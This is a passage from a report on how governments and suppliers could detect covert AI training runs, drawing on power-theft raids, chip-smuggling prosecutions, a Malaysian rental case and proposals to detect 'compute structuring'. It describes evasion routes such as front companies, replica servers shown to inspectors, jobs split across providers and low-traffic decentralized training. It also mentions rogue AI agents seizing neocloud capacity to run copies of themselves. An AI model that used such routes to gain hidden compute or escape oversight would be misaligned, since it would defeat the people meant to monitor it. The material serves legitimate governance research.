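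All 13,827 premises in the Malaysian count were stealing power. Miners who paid for their electricity broke no law, so the count cannot show whether TNB notices large loads that customers pay for.

### Iran's figures

The Iranian figures are larger, but less reliable because they come mostly from officials who blame miners for power cuts. TRT World's *Why is Bitcoin being blamed for power outages across Iran?* reports that officials claim to have shut 1,620 illegal mines in 18 months, with a combined load of 250 MW, or about 150 kW each. Omid Alavi, who runs a mining services firm, told TRT World that the government was shifting the blame for an outdated grid. He said mining used 300 MW of the 60,000 MW the system produces.

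Later claims are much higher. MEXC's *Iran Menyiapkan Rencana Penindakan Baru yang Menargetkan Penambangan Kripto Ilegal*, a news item on a cryptocurrency exchange's site, gives 427,000 active machines drawing more than 1,400 MW, over 95% of them unlicensed. Tehran province's electricity distributor had found 104 mines with 1,465 machines and a combined load of 3.4 MW. That is about 0.3% of the claimed machines, a tiny share even for one province of 31.

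Iran relies partly on informers, who can receive up to about $24 per tip, according to MEXC. In a recent case, Tehran's electricity distributor reported 110 machines in a commercial unit, and its security chief stressed both network monitoring and reports from citizens, according to ILNA's *کشف و ضبط مرکز غیرمجاز استخراج رمز ارز*. Assuming the same power per machine, that mine drew 230 to 360 kW.

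These cases also involved stolen or underpaid electricity. According to MEXC, more than 95% of the machines used unauthorised electricity, and TRT World reports that 45,000 confiscated machines had drawn 95 MW at a reduced rate. The clearest example of a licensed mine is a joint Iranian-Chinese one in Rafsanjan, which had a load of about 175 MW. The state electricity company knew where it was and closed it temporarily when the grid ran short of power.

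### What a supplier sees when the customer pays

Most commercial buildings use far more power by day than by night. A cluster in continuous use draws nearly the same amount at every hour, but so do many other customers. Koopmanschap and Barten identify which other customers have such steady loads at three sizes, using data centre counts from a 2023 survey of the industry by Konstantin Pilz and Lennart Heim.

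| Continuous load | H100-equivalents | Data centres worldwide above this load | Other customers with a similar load |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 MW | 10,000 | 335 to 1,325 | Smelters, chip factories, paper mills, chemical plants, large hospital and university campuses |
| 1 MW | 1,000 | No direct count; at most 30,000 | Large hospitals, hotels, cold stores, supermarkets, telephone exchanges |
| 0.1 MW | 100 | 10,000 to 30,000 | Mid-size businesses with refrigeration, telecoms or round-the-clock work, among millions of mid-size commercial customers in the United States |

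Pilz and Heim are only 70% confident in the range for the largest sites and think it is probably too low, because their data lack many company-owned and Chinese data centres. The range also predates most of the recent construction. Cryptocurrency mining adds more sites of the same kind. In 2024 the US Energy Information Administration identified 137 mining sites with an estimated combined capacity of 10,275 MW, some as large as 500 MW.

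A flat load is therefore not enough to identify AI at any size, but it narrows the search much more for the largest loads in the table. A government that asked suppliers for every continuous load above 10 MW would probably get a list of thousands of addresses, and it could quickly rule out the smelters and hospitals. Data centres and cryptocurrency mines would remain, and inspectors would have to ask each operator what the machines were doing. Below 1 MW the list would be too long to check by hand.

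Suppliers can also compare a load with the building it serves, which gives them an advantage over anyone relying on satellite images. An average American household uses about 850 kWh a month, or 1.2 kW around the clock. A house in Johor with 18 mining machines drew 30 to 50 times that. Koopmanschap and Barten make the same point about larger sites. A data centre that looks like an ordinary building may still draw an abnormal amount of power, so the two kinds of evidence work better together. However, TNB hunts for miners because they cost it money, and a supplier has less reason to investigate a profitable customer who pays for 50 times the usual consumption.

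The supplier also has little way to notice a switch from mining to AI, since both can use a connection's full capacity at all hours. It would probably hear of the switch from the company. American mining firms such as CleanSpark and MARA are starting to use their grid connections for AI data centres, according to ChinaTechNews, and *Global Hashrate Heatmap Update* (Philpot, 2026) describes a wave of capital moving the same way. Researchers have tried to distinguish training from other work using much finer power readings, taken close to the chips.

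### Applications for a grid connection

A large new load is visible before it is switched on, because the customer has to apply for a connection, name a site and state the peak load. The network operator then studies whether its lines can carry the load. A load of tens of megawatts usually needs its own substation.

Texas has put much of this into law. Senate Bill 6, passed in 2025, covers new or expanded loads of 75 MW or more at a single site, and the state's utility regulator may set a lower threshold. Applicants must pay at least $100,000 for an initial study and disclose whether they are pursuing a similar request elsewhere. An earlier Texas law requires cryptocurrency mines above 75 MW to register with the regulator. In October 2025 the US energy secretary proposed federal rules for loads above 20 MW that connect to the transmission grid.

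Among the runs in the earlier table, only the one at 175 MW is above the Texas threshold. The 10^26 run on H100s, at 35 MW, would fall below it but above the proposed federal one, and the same run on Rubin chips, at 4 MW, would fall below both. A small site still has to ask its local supplier for power, but its request looks like one from a cold store or a factory. An operator who takes over a building with enough capacity may not need to make a new request. Power generated on site doesn't pass through the supplier's meter, although neighbours can notice the generators, as they did with the gas turbines in Memphis.

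### Where training differs from mining

Electricity is the main running cost of a mine, and stealing it can determine whether the mine is profitable. Police estimated the Johor group's profit at RM80,000 to RM100,000 a month. The stolen power was worth RM67,500, so paying for it would have taken between two-thirds and five-sixths of that profit. Electricity is a much smaller share of the cost of training. A 10^26 FLOP run on H100s uses about 84 million kWh in 100 days, which costs $8.4 million at 10 cents per kWh, while renting the chips costs $235 million and buying the hardware costs about $1 billion. An operator who can afford the chips has almost no reason to steal the power, and without theft the authorities would not have the kind of evidence that led them to the Malaysian sites.

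The other difference, that training chips have to communicate with each other, makes training harder to hide. Each mining machine guesses on its own and needs only a slow internet connection, so a miner can spread a thousand machines over fifty houses without losing output. In ordinary pretraining, the chips constantly exchange corrections to the model over fast links inside one site, and training across separate sites means working around much slower connections. Spreading the 35 MW run over buildings like those in Johor would take 600 to 950 buildings, with 30 to 50 chips in each. The Johor group employed at least three men to run four buildings. At that ratio, the run would need 450 to 700 workers, each of whom would know at least one address.

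## Chip sales, smuggling cases and the count of missing chips

Chip sellers know which machines they shipped, whereas an electricity supplier knows only how much power a site draws. Since 2022 the United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China, which gives sellers a reason to ask where their chips end up. Buyers in China have paid middlemen to get around the rules. These smugglers have had to obtain thousands of modern chips without telling the seller who will use them, which is much of what a front for a covert run would have to do.

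### Who records the end user

Nvidia designs its chips and TSMC makes them. Most then go to server makers such as Super Micro, Dell and Lenovo, often as baseboards, circuit boards with eight chips each. The server maker adds processors, memory, networking and cooling (Mint, *What to know about Super Micro Computer*), then sells the finished machine to the company that will run it or to a reseller. The final owner can use the chips or rent them out.

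Of the companies in the supply chain, the exporter has the strongest reason to record the end user, meaning whoever will operate the chips, because it is liable if they go somewhere forbidden. Nvidia is one step further back but presumably keeps some records too. Mint's *US began investigating Singaporean company Megaspeed in 2024* reports that American investigators asked Nvidia in May 2025 for records of direct and indirect sales to one customer.

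These records rely on the buyer to name the end user, and that name goes unchecked unless someone later visits the site. A sale inside the United States needs no export licence, so the seller has less reason to ask who the end user is.

### A Houston dealer

Alan Hao Hsu and his Houston company, Hao Global, pleaded guilty to smuggling in October 2025, in an investigation called Operation Gatekeeper. The Justice Department's *U.S. authorities shut down major China-linked AI tech smuggling network* says that between October 2024 and May 2025 Hsu and others exported, or tried to export, at least $160 million worth of H100 and H200 chips. (The H200 is an H100 with more memory.) Wire transfers from China provided more than $50 million for the purchases.

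According to court documents quoted by The Wire China, a company called Fortune Global wired Hao Global $1.5 million on 15 January 2025. Two days later Hsu paid Lenovo the same amount as a deposit on a $55.6 million order for 300 baseboards, which held 800 H100s and 1,600 H200s. Lenovo therefore had a Texan customer on its books, but someone else had supplied the money. The two payments alone would have looked to a bank like a computer dealer taking a deposit and ordering computers.

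Prosecutors charged two more men, Fanyue Gong and Benlin Yuan, with related offences. They allege that Gong's associates bought chips through straw purchasers, who told sellers the chips were for American customers or for countries to which they could be sold without a licence.

The Commerce Department's export enforcement office in Dallas, Homeland Security Investigations and the FBI ran the case and seized more than $50 million worth of chips. The department does not say what first alerted them. The exports went on for about eight months, and Hsu's plea came a year after they began.

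### Servers bought through Southeast Asia

A larger case became public in March 2026. The Justice Department's *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology* accuses a co-founder of an American server maker, a manager in its Taiwan office and an outside broker of sending servers to China through a company in Southeast Asia. The Indian Express' *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* reports that the server maker is widely believed to be Super Micro and that the scheme began around October 2023. Super Micro is not a defendant.

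The Southeast Asian company bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers in 2024 and 2025. The manufacturer's staff approved the orders based on documents that named this company as the end user. Prosecutors say that servers worth at least $510 million went to China between late April and mid-May 2025 alone.

The buyer's warehouses then passed as genuine when the manufacturer audited the buyer in August 2025 and when a Commerce Department officer inspected the supposedly stored servers that December. According to the indictment, the machines shown both times were non-working replicas, and the real servers had already been removed. Prosecutors have surveillance footage of the broker preparing for the Commerce inspection.

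The broker, Ting-Wei Sun, pleaded guilty in October 2026, and the co-founder, Yih-Shyan Liaw, denies the charges (Constantin, 2026, *Super Micro case fixer pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China*). Taiwan has separately indicted nine people over forged documents for server exports to China, reportedly including a senior manager at Nvidia and two Super Micro employees (Slashdot, 2026, *Nvidia Senior Manager Linked To Supermicro Scheme Smuggling AI Servers To China*, repeating a report by Ars Technica).

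If the allegations are right, the scheme ran for 22 months before the manufacturer's audit and 29 months before the arrests, with help from inside the seller. A front company without such help would have to get past compliance staff with no stake in the sale, which may be harder. But the Southeast Asian company was a plausible customer, and honest staff might not have turned it away.

### Megaspeed

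Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, was easier to notice. Khaleej Times' *What is Megaspeed?* (2026), citing the company's business filings, reports that its assets grew from $33 million in 2023 to $3 billion in 2024 and its revenue from nothing to $294 million. Its sole owner, Swiftdata, is another Singapore company with the same two listed officers. According to a Bloomberg count repeated in HeadTopics' *Megaspeed Blacklisted by US for Nvidia Chip Diversion Suspicions*, Megaspeed and its affiliates had imported at least $4.6 billion worth of Nvidia hardware by November 2025, more than any other buyer in Southeast Asia.

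The Commerce Department began investigating Megaspeed in 2024 after identifying suspicious activity. In June 2025 American officials and Singaporean police inspected the company and interviewed Alice Huang, then its chief executive, and Nvidia put it on a "no sell" list. On 23 November 2026 the department added Megaspeed and six other companies to its Entity List, a trade blacklist. Companies on the list need a licence to receive American goods and will probably not get one.

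After more than two years of investigation, the authorities have still not said publicly whether Megaspeed's chips went to China. The rule that added the company to the US Entity List cites a "significant risk" of diversion but does not say that any occurred, as Bot Mutiny's *Megaspeed Added to U.S. Entity List by Commerce* (2026) points out. The authorities have disclosed no charges against the company. Megaspeed says that it obeys American export controls, according to The Korea Times' *US blacklists Megaspeed cloud company linked to Nvidia scandal* (2026), and it has hired an American law firm to count its chips, according to CNA's *Nvidia customer Megaspeed says it cooperated with US inspections* (2026). Singapore is also still investigating. Its prime minister said the question is whether the company broke Singapore's own laws, according to The Standard's *Singapore investigating Nvidia-linked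 Megaspeed after US blacklisting*, and Singapore does not enforce other countries' export controls.

Part of the suspicion is that Chinese companies rented Megaspeed's chips in overseas data centres, without moving them. If so, even a perfect record of each chip's location would not have revealed a problem.

### What the money would buy

Most published figures are in dollars, so comparing them with a training run requires a price per chip. Hsu's Lenovo order works out at about $23,000 per chip for bare baseboards. All the hardware for xAI's Colossus cluster cost about $35,000 per chip. The table uses both prices and treats every chip as an H100 running at 40% utilisation.

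| Purchases | Value | Chips | FLOP in 100 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operation Gatekeeper exports, including attempts | $160 million | 4,600–6,900 | 1.6–2.4×10^25 |
| Servers diverted in a few weeks of 2025 | $510 million | 15,000–22,000 | 5–8×10^25 |
| All servers sold to the Southeast Asian buyer | $2.5 billion | 71,000–108,000 | 2.5–3.7×10^26 |
| Megaspeed's imports | $4.6 billion | 131,000–199,000 | 4.5–6.9×10^26 |

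The chip counts are rough because some of the servers held B200s, a newer chip that costs more and runs faster. But the smallest case in the table involved about enough hardware to repeat GPT-4's training run in 100 days, and the servers in the second row could have completed at least half of a 10^26 run. Both of the proven or partly proven schemes ran for more than 100 days before anyone was arrested or pleaded guilty.

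These are the schemes that investigators found, and the size of the whole trade can only be estimated. The best-known estimate, published in 2025 by the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, is that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips were smuggled into China in 2024, with a median of 140,000. The range is wide because the think tank had to rely on press reports and other indirect evidence.

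The later court cases make the bottom of that range look too low. At the prices above, the Southeast Asian buyer's purchases alone come to 71,000 to 108,000 chips over two years. If most of them went to China, as Sun's plea suggests, they would equal a large part of the median figure for a single year.

### Chips without a known owner

Another way to look for missing chips is to start with everything the makers sold and subtract what known companies own. Epoch AI has done this, and Koopmanschap and Barten give the result. Of 20.2 million advanced AI chips worldwide, Epoch AI traced 15.7 million, or 78%, to the company that owns them. Of the remaining 4.5 million it attributes 1.12 million to China and 3.36 million to other owners. (The figure of 15 million H100-equivalents given earlier comes from a different Epoch AI data set.)

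A chip usually goes untraced because its owner has never published enough for it to be counted. Koopmanschap and Barten attribute the 3.36 million untraced chips to a mix of smaller known companies and unknown ones, and think further work could trace many of them. They expect about a million to remain, and use that number as a rough ceiling on the size of the largest hidden cluster. That ceiling matters more for governments than for a rogue AI. The remaining chips would also have many different histories, so they are unlikely to all be in one hall.

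Even a chip traced to an owner may not be where that owner says it is. In the Super Micro case, paperwork showed that a Southeast Asian company owned the servers until somebody disproved it, and a count based on sales records would have put the servers in the wrong country. Knowing who owns a chip also doesn't establish which building it is in. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, when Epoch AI had traced 78% of the chips to an owner, its map of data centres covered only 15% of the chips.

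The count is also too imprecise to show a single run. A 5% error in the total would be a million chips, about as many as Epoch AI attributes to China. A count like this could still show that a country holds far more chips than it admits.

### Tracking chips instead of buildings

Scher and Thiergart recommend tracking chips rather than searching for secret data centres, partly because the chip supply chain is narrow and small sites are hard to find. They also argue that inspectors who started from buildings would mostly visit irrelevant ones, some of which hold classified government networks. They cite a 2024 estimate that more than 80% of the electricity data centres use goes to work other than AI. Chip tracking could instead begin at the fewer than 20 factories that AI chip production depends on.

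The smuggling cases support them on one point. Export investigators, auditors and people reading company filings raised the suspicions, and nobody found the chips by looking for a building. The buildings involved, such as a rented warehouse, were ordinary.

But the supply chain is narrow only at the top. Every diversion described here took place after the first sale, among resellers and customers, which number in the thousands. Scher and Thiergart accept that their approach depends on preventing smuggling. Of the eight proposals for international AI agreements that Koopmanschap and Barten compare, seven include a register of chip locations, but only two include measures to detect illegal trade in chips.

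Small quantities are a particular problem for chip tracking. The first shipment in Hsu's Lenovo order was to be 32 baseboards, or 256 chips, which he would collect from a distributor. A 10^24 FLOP training run needs about 290 chips. Koopmanschap and Barten concede that stealing chips in transit gets easier as the number needed falls, although they see no size at which tracking stops working altogether. H100s that went missing in 2024 still work, and Koopmanschap and Barten note that tracking new chips leaves those already sold to be found some other way.

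The biggest gap in this record, for a covert run, is that every case involves moving chips across a border. Smugglers came to official attention because China is a forbidden destination. A front company that bought and ran 2,900 H100s in Texas would break no export rule and would not need a false end user abroad. It would still have to give the seller a believable purpose, but a small cloud company could plausibly buy that many chips. Gong's alleged straw purchasers posed as such buyers, presumably because sellers ask them fewer questions.

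Since 19 November 2026, a shipment of high-end AI chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand, Indonesia or Brazil has needed a US licence unless the buyer is a US company or its subsidiary, according to Tom's Hardware's *US blacklists Megaspeed, but leaves potential loophole for lower-performance chips*. The US government, rather than the seller, now asks who the end user is before the sale, but the buyer still supplies the answer.

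### Checking a chip's location

A location check would measure where a chip is instead of relying on the buyer's word. In the general method Scher and Thiergart describe, each chip holds a secret key, a number stored only on that chip. Servers at known places around the world send the chip a challenge, the chip signs its answer with the key, and the servers time the reply.

A chip's response time limits how far away it can be, because no signal travels faster than light. In optical fibre, a signal covers about 200 kilometres per millisecond. If a server in Singapore receives a chip's reply within 2 milliseconds of sending a request, the chip must be within about 200 kilometres. A reply from a chip in Beijing, about 4,500 kilometres away, would take at least 45 milliseconds. Network delays can make a chip seem further away than it is, but not closer.

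Anyone who extracts the key can defeat the check, because another machine in the right place can then answer for the chip. Scher and Thiergart therefore think the chips need better protection against tampering before the check can be relied on. For chips without that protection, they suggest that inspectors count the machines and leave security cameras behind. The replicas in the Super Micro case show that a count can be wrong if the inspector does not switch the machines on.

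When these cases began, laws and software for locating chips were at an early stage. The Chip Security Act, a bill introduced in Congress in May 2025, would require makers to build location verification into export-controlled chips. In December 2025 Nvidia announced monitoring software that can report where its chips are, but data-centre operators choose whether to install it. Honest operators can use it, for example, to list their own machines, but smugglers would not install it, so a voluntary check mostly confirms the location of chips that nobody was worried about.

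A compulsory check would be more useful, because a chip that stopped responding would be a warning sign. It would have exposed servers that moved from a warehouse in Southeast Asia to China. It would not have flagged the Texan front, whose chips would be where the sales record listed them, or a foreign customer renting chips in an approved data centre.

### DeepSeek's chips

DeepSeek-V3 is the best-known example of a declared run whose owner's total stock of chips remains in dispute. According to its technical report, DeepSeek trained the model on 2,048 H800s. Nvidia made the H800, a version of the H100 with slower links between chips, for the Chinese market until Washington banned it too in October 2023. The run took about 2.8 million chip-hours, or 57 days. At a rental price of $2 per chip-hour, it cost $5.6 million, which drew attention in early 2025 because American companies were spending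 far more.

Outsiders can check part of this. The counting method gives about 3.3×10^24 FLOP for training the model. Spread over 2,048 chips for 57 days, that is about 3.3×10^14 FLOP/s per chip, or a third of the chip's 16-bit speed, which is within the usual 30–50% range. DeepSeek did much of the work at 8 bits, where the rated speed is twice as high, so the chips used a smaller share of their rated speed by that measure. Either way, the calculation doesn't imply more hardware than the company declared.

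Estimates of DeepSeek's total chip holdings were far higher. In early 2025, the research firm SemiAnalysis estimated that it had about 50,000 Nvidia chips of the H100's generation, including H800s, H100s and H20s, a weaker chip that was then legal to sell to China. Alexandr Wang, who ran the data company Scale AI at the time, said that DeepSeek had about 50,000 H100s that it could not talk about because of export controls. Wang's claim implies large-scale smuggling, while much of SemiAnalysis's total could have been acquired legally. American officials later alleged that DeepSeek had obtained restricted chips, and Nvidia replied that DeepSeek had used lawfully acquired H800s.

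The two sets of numbers are consistent. DeepSeek's figure covers one training run and explicitly excludes earlier research and experiments, and 2,048 chips would be about 4% of a stock of 50,000. A company can describe a run accurately without disclosing the rest of its hardware, and an outsider who knew its total number of chips could not work out from that which runs had taken place.

No one outside DeepSeek has established how many chips it has or how it got them, even though it is one of the most closely watched AI companies in the world, with published papers, named staff and rivals who had good reason to look. The United States has held off putting it on the Entity List, according to the Korea Times. The 2,048 chips would have drawn about 2.5 MW, less than any site the satellite classifier recognised, and their number is public only because DeepSeek published it.

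## Rented servers in Malaysia and what a cloud provider can see

A company that rents chips does not buy, ship or house them, so it leaves none of the customs and resale records that exposed the smugglers. It deals mainly with the owner of the servers. In June 2025, a *Wall Street Journal* report on a Chinese AI developer that had rented chips in Malaysia showed publicly what such an owner knows and what it does with that knowledge.

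### Sixty hard drives

According to Huang and Lin's *Chinese AI Companies Dodge U.S. Chip Curbs* (2025), four engineers flew from Beijing to Malaysia in early March 2025, each with 15 hard drives in a suitcase. The drives held 80 terabytes of spreadsheets, images and video clips. Their employer had rented about 300 servers with advanced Nvidia chips at a Malaysian data centre. The engineers loaded the data, and by June they had flown home with several hundred gigabytes of results, including a model's parameters.

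The export ban covered the sale of such chips to China but did not clearly cover renting them elsewhere, because the US Commerce Department did not treat cloud computing as an export (Wise 2026, *House Passes Remote Access Security Act*). In May 2025, however, the department warned American companies to take steps against customers who used their chips to train Chinese models.

The developer had used the same data centre through a subsidiary in Singapore since July 2024. Then Nvidia and its vendors began to audit end users more strictly. Late in 2024 the data centre asked the developer to work through a Malaysian company instead, which both sides thought might attract less scrutiny. The developer registered one in Kuala Lumpur, with three Malaysian citizens as directors and an offshore holding company as its parent.

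So the data centre knew who its customer was. The new company was set up to satisfy Nvidia and the server vendors, who relied on what the data centre told them. The case is therefore poor evidence of what a provider would fail to notice, but it shows that a provider can notice and keep quiet.

The two reporters raised the public questions after speaking to people involved and finding the company's registration. The Star's *Miti probes alleged breach involving Nvidia-powered AI chips* (2025) reports that on 18 June Malaysia's trade ministry said it was checking whether anyone had broken local law. The ministry added that servers with Nvidia chips were not controlled goods under the country's Strategic Trade Act. AFP's *Malaysia is verifying media reports that the country is being used* (2025) describes the issue as evasion of American controls, which the ministry was not checking. No result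 of the check appears to be public.

In July 2025 Malaysia began to require a permit for American AI chips that leave the country or pass through it, according to MITI's *Export, Transshipment and Transit of High-Performance AI Chips of US Origin* (2025). A customer who rents chips inside Malaysia doesn't need one, because the chips stay there. The United States introduced rules on renting on 16 November 2026, twenty months after the flight. Associated Press' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026) reports that overseas data centres must now identify their end users if they serve companies in China, Russia, Iran, Cuba and some other countries. They also have 90 days to get licences before supplying "significant computing power" to Chinese firms, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs tilt Malaysia's data centres towards American giants* (2026).

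### What 300 servers could train

The servers held 2,400 chips at most, by the count in Shilov's *Malaysia investigates Chinese use of Nvidia-powered servers in the country*. That is eight per server. Huang and Lin do not name the type of chip. If they were H100s running at 40% utilisation, then 100 days would give

2,400 × 10^15 FLOP/s × 0.4 × 8.64 million seconds ≈ 8.3×10^24 FLOP.

This is about two and a half times the compute used to train DeepSeek-V3 and two-fifths of the estimate for GPT-4. With A100s, which are a generation older and about a third as fast, it would be 2.6×10^24. Only about 100 days passed between the flight and the article, so the real run on H100s was probably no larger than the first figure and may have been much smaller.

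Such a rental draws about 2.9 MW and costs about $20 million at $3.39 per chip-hour. The same machines would exceed the EU AI Act's threshold of 10^25 FLOP at 50% utilisation but not at 40%. To know whether a customer had crossed the threshold, the provider would have to measure how hard the chips worked, because the number of machines billed would be the same in both cases.

A contract of this size was not unusual in Malaysia. Huang and Lin mention a Beijing firm that took over a lease there on 200 AI servers the data centre had set aside for an American cloud company. Malaysia's data centres had a capacity of about 1.4 gigawatts by November 2026, and the 300 servers would have used 0.2% of it.

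### What a provider knows without opening a file

A cloud provider needs a good deal of information just to run its business. Seferis and Fist (2026) sort this information by level of detail in *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible*, drawing on earlier work by Lennart Heim and colleagues.

Cloud providers keep a customer's name, billing address, card details and IP addresses, and the time and device of each login. When the customer orders chips, the provider also learns how many, what type and for how long, because it has to set those machines aside.

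Cloud providers monitor their equipment by recording traffic between servers, data entering and leaving the site, and electricity use. Some also record how busy each chip and its memory are. Providers don't collect the customer's code, training data or settings, because doing so would breach the customer's privacy. Heim and colleagues suggest that chips could one day certify facts about a job without revealing its content, and think it would take two to four years to build this feature into them.

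These readings are informative because pretraining has an unusual traffic pattern. It keeps the links between chips busy for weeks, but little needs to cross the site's boundary except the large training dataset at the start and a much smaller file of parameters at the end. A cluster that answers requests from the public exchanges data with the outside world all day.

In the Malaysian case, monitoring network traffic at the boundary would have shown little, because four engineers carried the 80 TB of data in on sixty drives. The staff who let them in to load it hardly needed network monitoring to notice. Sending the data over a connection of one gigabit per second would have taken about a week, and the provider would have seen it arrive. Huang and Lin's sources expected an internet transfer to take months, which suggests a much slower line.

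A provider can tell from its orders that a customer has reserved 2,400 linked chips for three months, and few uses other than training or heavy inference would justify the cost. Researchers have also tested how well the finer readings distinguish training from other work.

### Large clouds, small clouds and landlords

How much a provider sees depends on how much of the system it runs. The table compares three common arrangements.

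| | Cloud that manages the servers | Firm renting out whole machines | Landlord of data-centre space |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer | Account holder, payments, logins | Company on the contract, payments | Tenant, who may have customers of its own |
| Chips and duration | Exact | Exact | Length of lease; chips only if the tenant says |
| Links between servers | Traffic on its own network | Traffic on its own network | Usually the tenant's network |
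| Utilisation | Often, down to the chip | Power; chip readings if the customer allows | Power only |
| Data in and out | Volume | Volume | Volume, if it supplies the connection |

The large clouds mostly fit the first column. Neoclouds, newer companies that specialise in renting out AI chips, typically fit the second. Some of the biggest AI developers are their customers. *Most Neoclouds Suck At Security* (Nanos, Harshe and Bhatt, 2026) reports that these developers rent bare machines and generally give the operator read-only access. The customer then controls the operating system, and the operator has to rely more on power and network readings. A covert customer who asked for these terms would be making the same request as the most respectable customers.

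Neoclouds are also growing fast. Asianet Newsable's *NBIS, IREN, CRWV At Risk?* gives second-quarter 2026 revenue of $2.58 billion for CoreWeave, up about 110% in a year, and $582 million for Nebius, up 454%. At firms growing this fast, large orders from unfamiliar customers may come in weekly.

Nanos and colleagues tested clusters from 25 providers between April and July 2026. At some providers, one customer could see information about others, and in one case could run programs on another customer's machines. The team demonstrated this between two of its own accounts, and every provider either fixed its faults or confirmed a fix within 90 days. Such faults weaken everything in the first row of the table, because the party using a machine may not be the one that rented it.

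Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of the AI companies OpenAI and Safe Superintelligence, wrote on X in early September 2026 that neoclouds "have limited cybersecurity". He predicted that the next agents to go rogue will "try taking over a neocloud to run more copies", and called on these companies to strengthen their defences. In his scenario, the agents steal computing time for inference. Training a large model on stolen machines would be harder to keep up, since it would occupy thousands of linked chips for weeks while paying customers wanted them.

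Asianet Newsable also reports that CoreWeave cites login controls, encryption and network controls, while Nebius cites a partnership with the security firm CrowdStrike. These measures are meant to keep intruders out and have little bearing on a customer who signs a contract.

Nvidia requires its cloud partners to supply certain know-your-customer information and to keep Chinese business to 49% of their services, according to The Straits Times' *Malaysia working with Singapore, US against chip smuggling*. In November 2026 it said it would stop selling to buyers that rent more than half of their chips to Chinese firms, as NDTV Profit's *Nvidia's New 50% China Rule* reports. These limits depend on customers' nationality being recorded accurately, and the company in Kuala Lumpur would count as Malaysian unless somebody asked about its offshore parent.

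AI developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic publish reports on accounts they have closed for misuse of their models. They can identify misuse because users type requests into the developer's own system. A firm that rents out chips has no such requests to read, so it has much less evidence for deciding whether to close an account.

The owner of a data centre is further from the computing than the company that operates the chips or the customer that uses them. The Business Times' *Malaysia to put data centres on alert over US-blacklisted firms* (2026) describes an example in Johor, where the Malaysian company YTL owns a data centre. The *New York Times* reported that Speedmatrix, the local arm of Megaspeed, operated Nvidia chips there on behalf of the Chinese technology group Alibaba. An Alibaba subsidiary had also financed Megaspeed through Speedmatrix, which pledged its equipment as security.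 YTL called reports that its data centres had helped transfer Nvidia chips to Chinese customers "completely untrue". It said that it supplied space, power, cooling and connectivity, and that the new American rule did not affect this part of its business.

YTL's answer may well be accurate, and it shows how little a landlord has to know about who uses its data centre. Malaysian regulations do not require data centres to disclose their end users, although people in the industry estimate that about half of the country's capacity serves the Chinese market. The government is considering a law that, according to the trade minister in *Malaysia weighs law to monitor data centre operations, chips use* (2026), would make companies planning data centres disclose each site's operator, location and number of chips. He did not mention the tenant's customers, whose identity is the question in the Johor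 case. After the United States blacklisted Megaspeed and Speedmatrix, Malaysia's investment agency advised data centres to shut them out, but this approach only works for companies already on a list.

### Adding up the pieces

Compute structuring means splitting a large training job into smaller ones, spread over time, accounts or providers, so that no single piece is large enough to trigger a report. Seferis and Fist borrow the term from banking, where criminals break up large payments for the same reason. They argue that providers could detect it mostly with data they already have.

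Their argument depends on five assumptions:

- Fewer than ten providers can host the largest training runs.
- Providers can record the readings described above while protecting privacy.
- Providers know who their customers are.
- Providers report large jobs to one another or to a central body, possibly with code numbers in place of names.
- A developer wants its model within about 18 months, so a method that stretches the run to three years or more has done its job.

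Detection then takes two steps. The first sorts individual jobs by total operations, operations per second, and the speed of the links between servers. The provider labels a job "training" if it exceeds the limits on all three or the customer declares it as training, and "potentially training" if it exceeds one or two. Seferis and Fist suggest a limit of 10^24 total operations, where the law sets 10^26, so that the pieces of a larger run still get a label.

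The second step adds up each customer's labelled jobs, combining those that follow one another, those that run side by side and exchange a lot of data, and mixtures of the two. An inspector should look at the customer if the combined operations reach the legal threshold, or if the combined speed could finish a frontier model in less than three or four years.

Cutting a run into consecutive pieces doesn't help a customer stay under the speed limit, because five jobs of 20 days run at the same speed as one job of 100 days on the same chips. The paper gives no number for the limit, but the assumptions imply one. Finishing 10^26 operations in three years takes about 1.06×10^18 FLOP/s, the rated speed of about 1,060 H100s. If the provider counts rated speed, as the first step does, the Malaysian customer's 2,400 chips would be more than double the limit, and the case would go to an inspector.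 At 40% utilisation, the chips' actual speed would be just below the limit.

Seferis and Fist support the method with arguments and did not test it on real or simulated jobs. They point out that the public records of data-centre workloads do not represent frontier training. Their best argument is that a customer who disguises training as something else can only add activity, because the job still needs its operations, speed and links. An inspector may therefore visit many innocent customers but should not miss a large run.

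They accept this burden because they expect few customers of that size, which seems fair for now. The roughly 4 million H100-equivalents outside the five largest owners could supply at most 3,800 customers with 1,060 chips each, and the real number must be far lower. But the burden would grow quickly. About 60 Rubin chips reach the same speed at 8-bit precision. If training methods keep improving at their present rate, a limit meant to catch models of the same ability would have to fall to 39 H100s, or five servers, within three years. Seferis and Fist recommend revising the limits regularly but do not say how many customers inspectors would then have to visit.

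The paper identifies one case in which the method fails, a run whose parts train almost independently. Jobs at different sites normally exchange updates roughly as large as the model itself. For a model with 100 billion parameters at 2 bytes each, that is 200 gigabytes per update, and a long run has about a million updates. Newer methods cut the traffic about 500-fold, which would still leave about 400 TB over the run, in a regular pattern that a provider could recognise. The experiments that Seferis and Fist cite used these methods on models of up to a billion parameters with 32 chips, and later projects have gone further. According to Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet*, reinforcement learning, a form of post-training in which a model learns from scored attempts at a task, needs fewer updates between chips. As developers do more of it, the links between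 servers become a weaker sign of training.

A cloud provider needs information from other providers once a customer uses more than one. If two clouds each hosted 1,000 H100s for the same customer, each would see less than the limit of 1,060, and only someone with both sets of records could add them together. Seferis and Fist say that providers share such records only partly today, that the main obstacle is getting governments to agree, and that companies could start without waiting for an agreement. In Transformer's article, Heim and fellow researcher Konstantin Pilz recommend a similar exchange and argue that only about a dozen companies own enough data centres for a frontier run.

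That short list applies to the largest runs and gets longer for smaller ones. Nanos and colleagues borrowed clusters from 25 neoclouds for one round of tests. A system linking ten large companies would have missed the Malaysian data centre unless one of them owned the servers.

The second step also depends on identifying the customer, because it adds up all the jobs that belong to one customer. Two companies with different directors count as two customers, even if the same person pays for both. Heavy traffic between their machines would link them, but jobs run one after another don't produce such traffic. For those jobs, the method is only as reliable as the provider's knowledge of who owns each company.

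### A customer who pays

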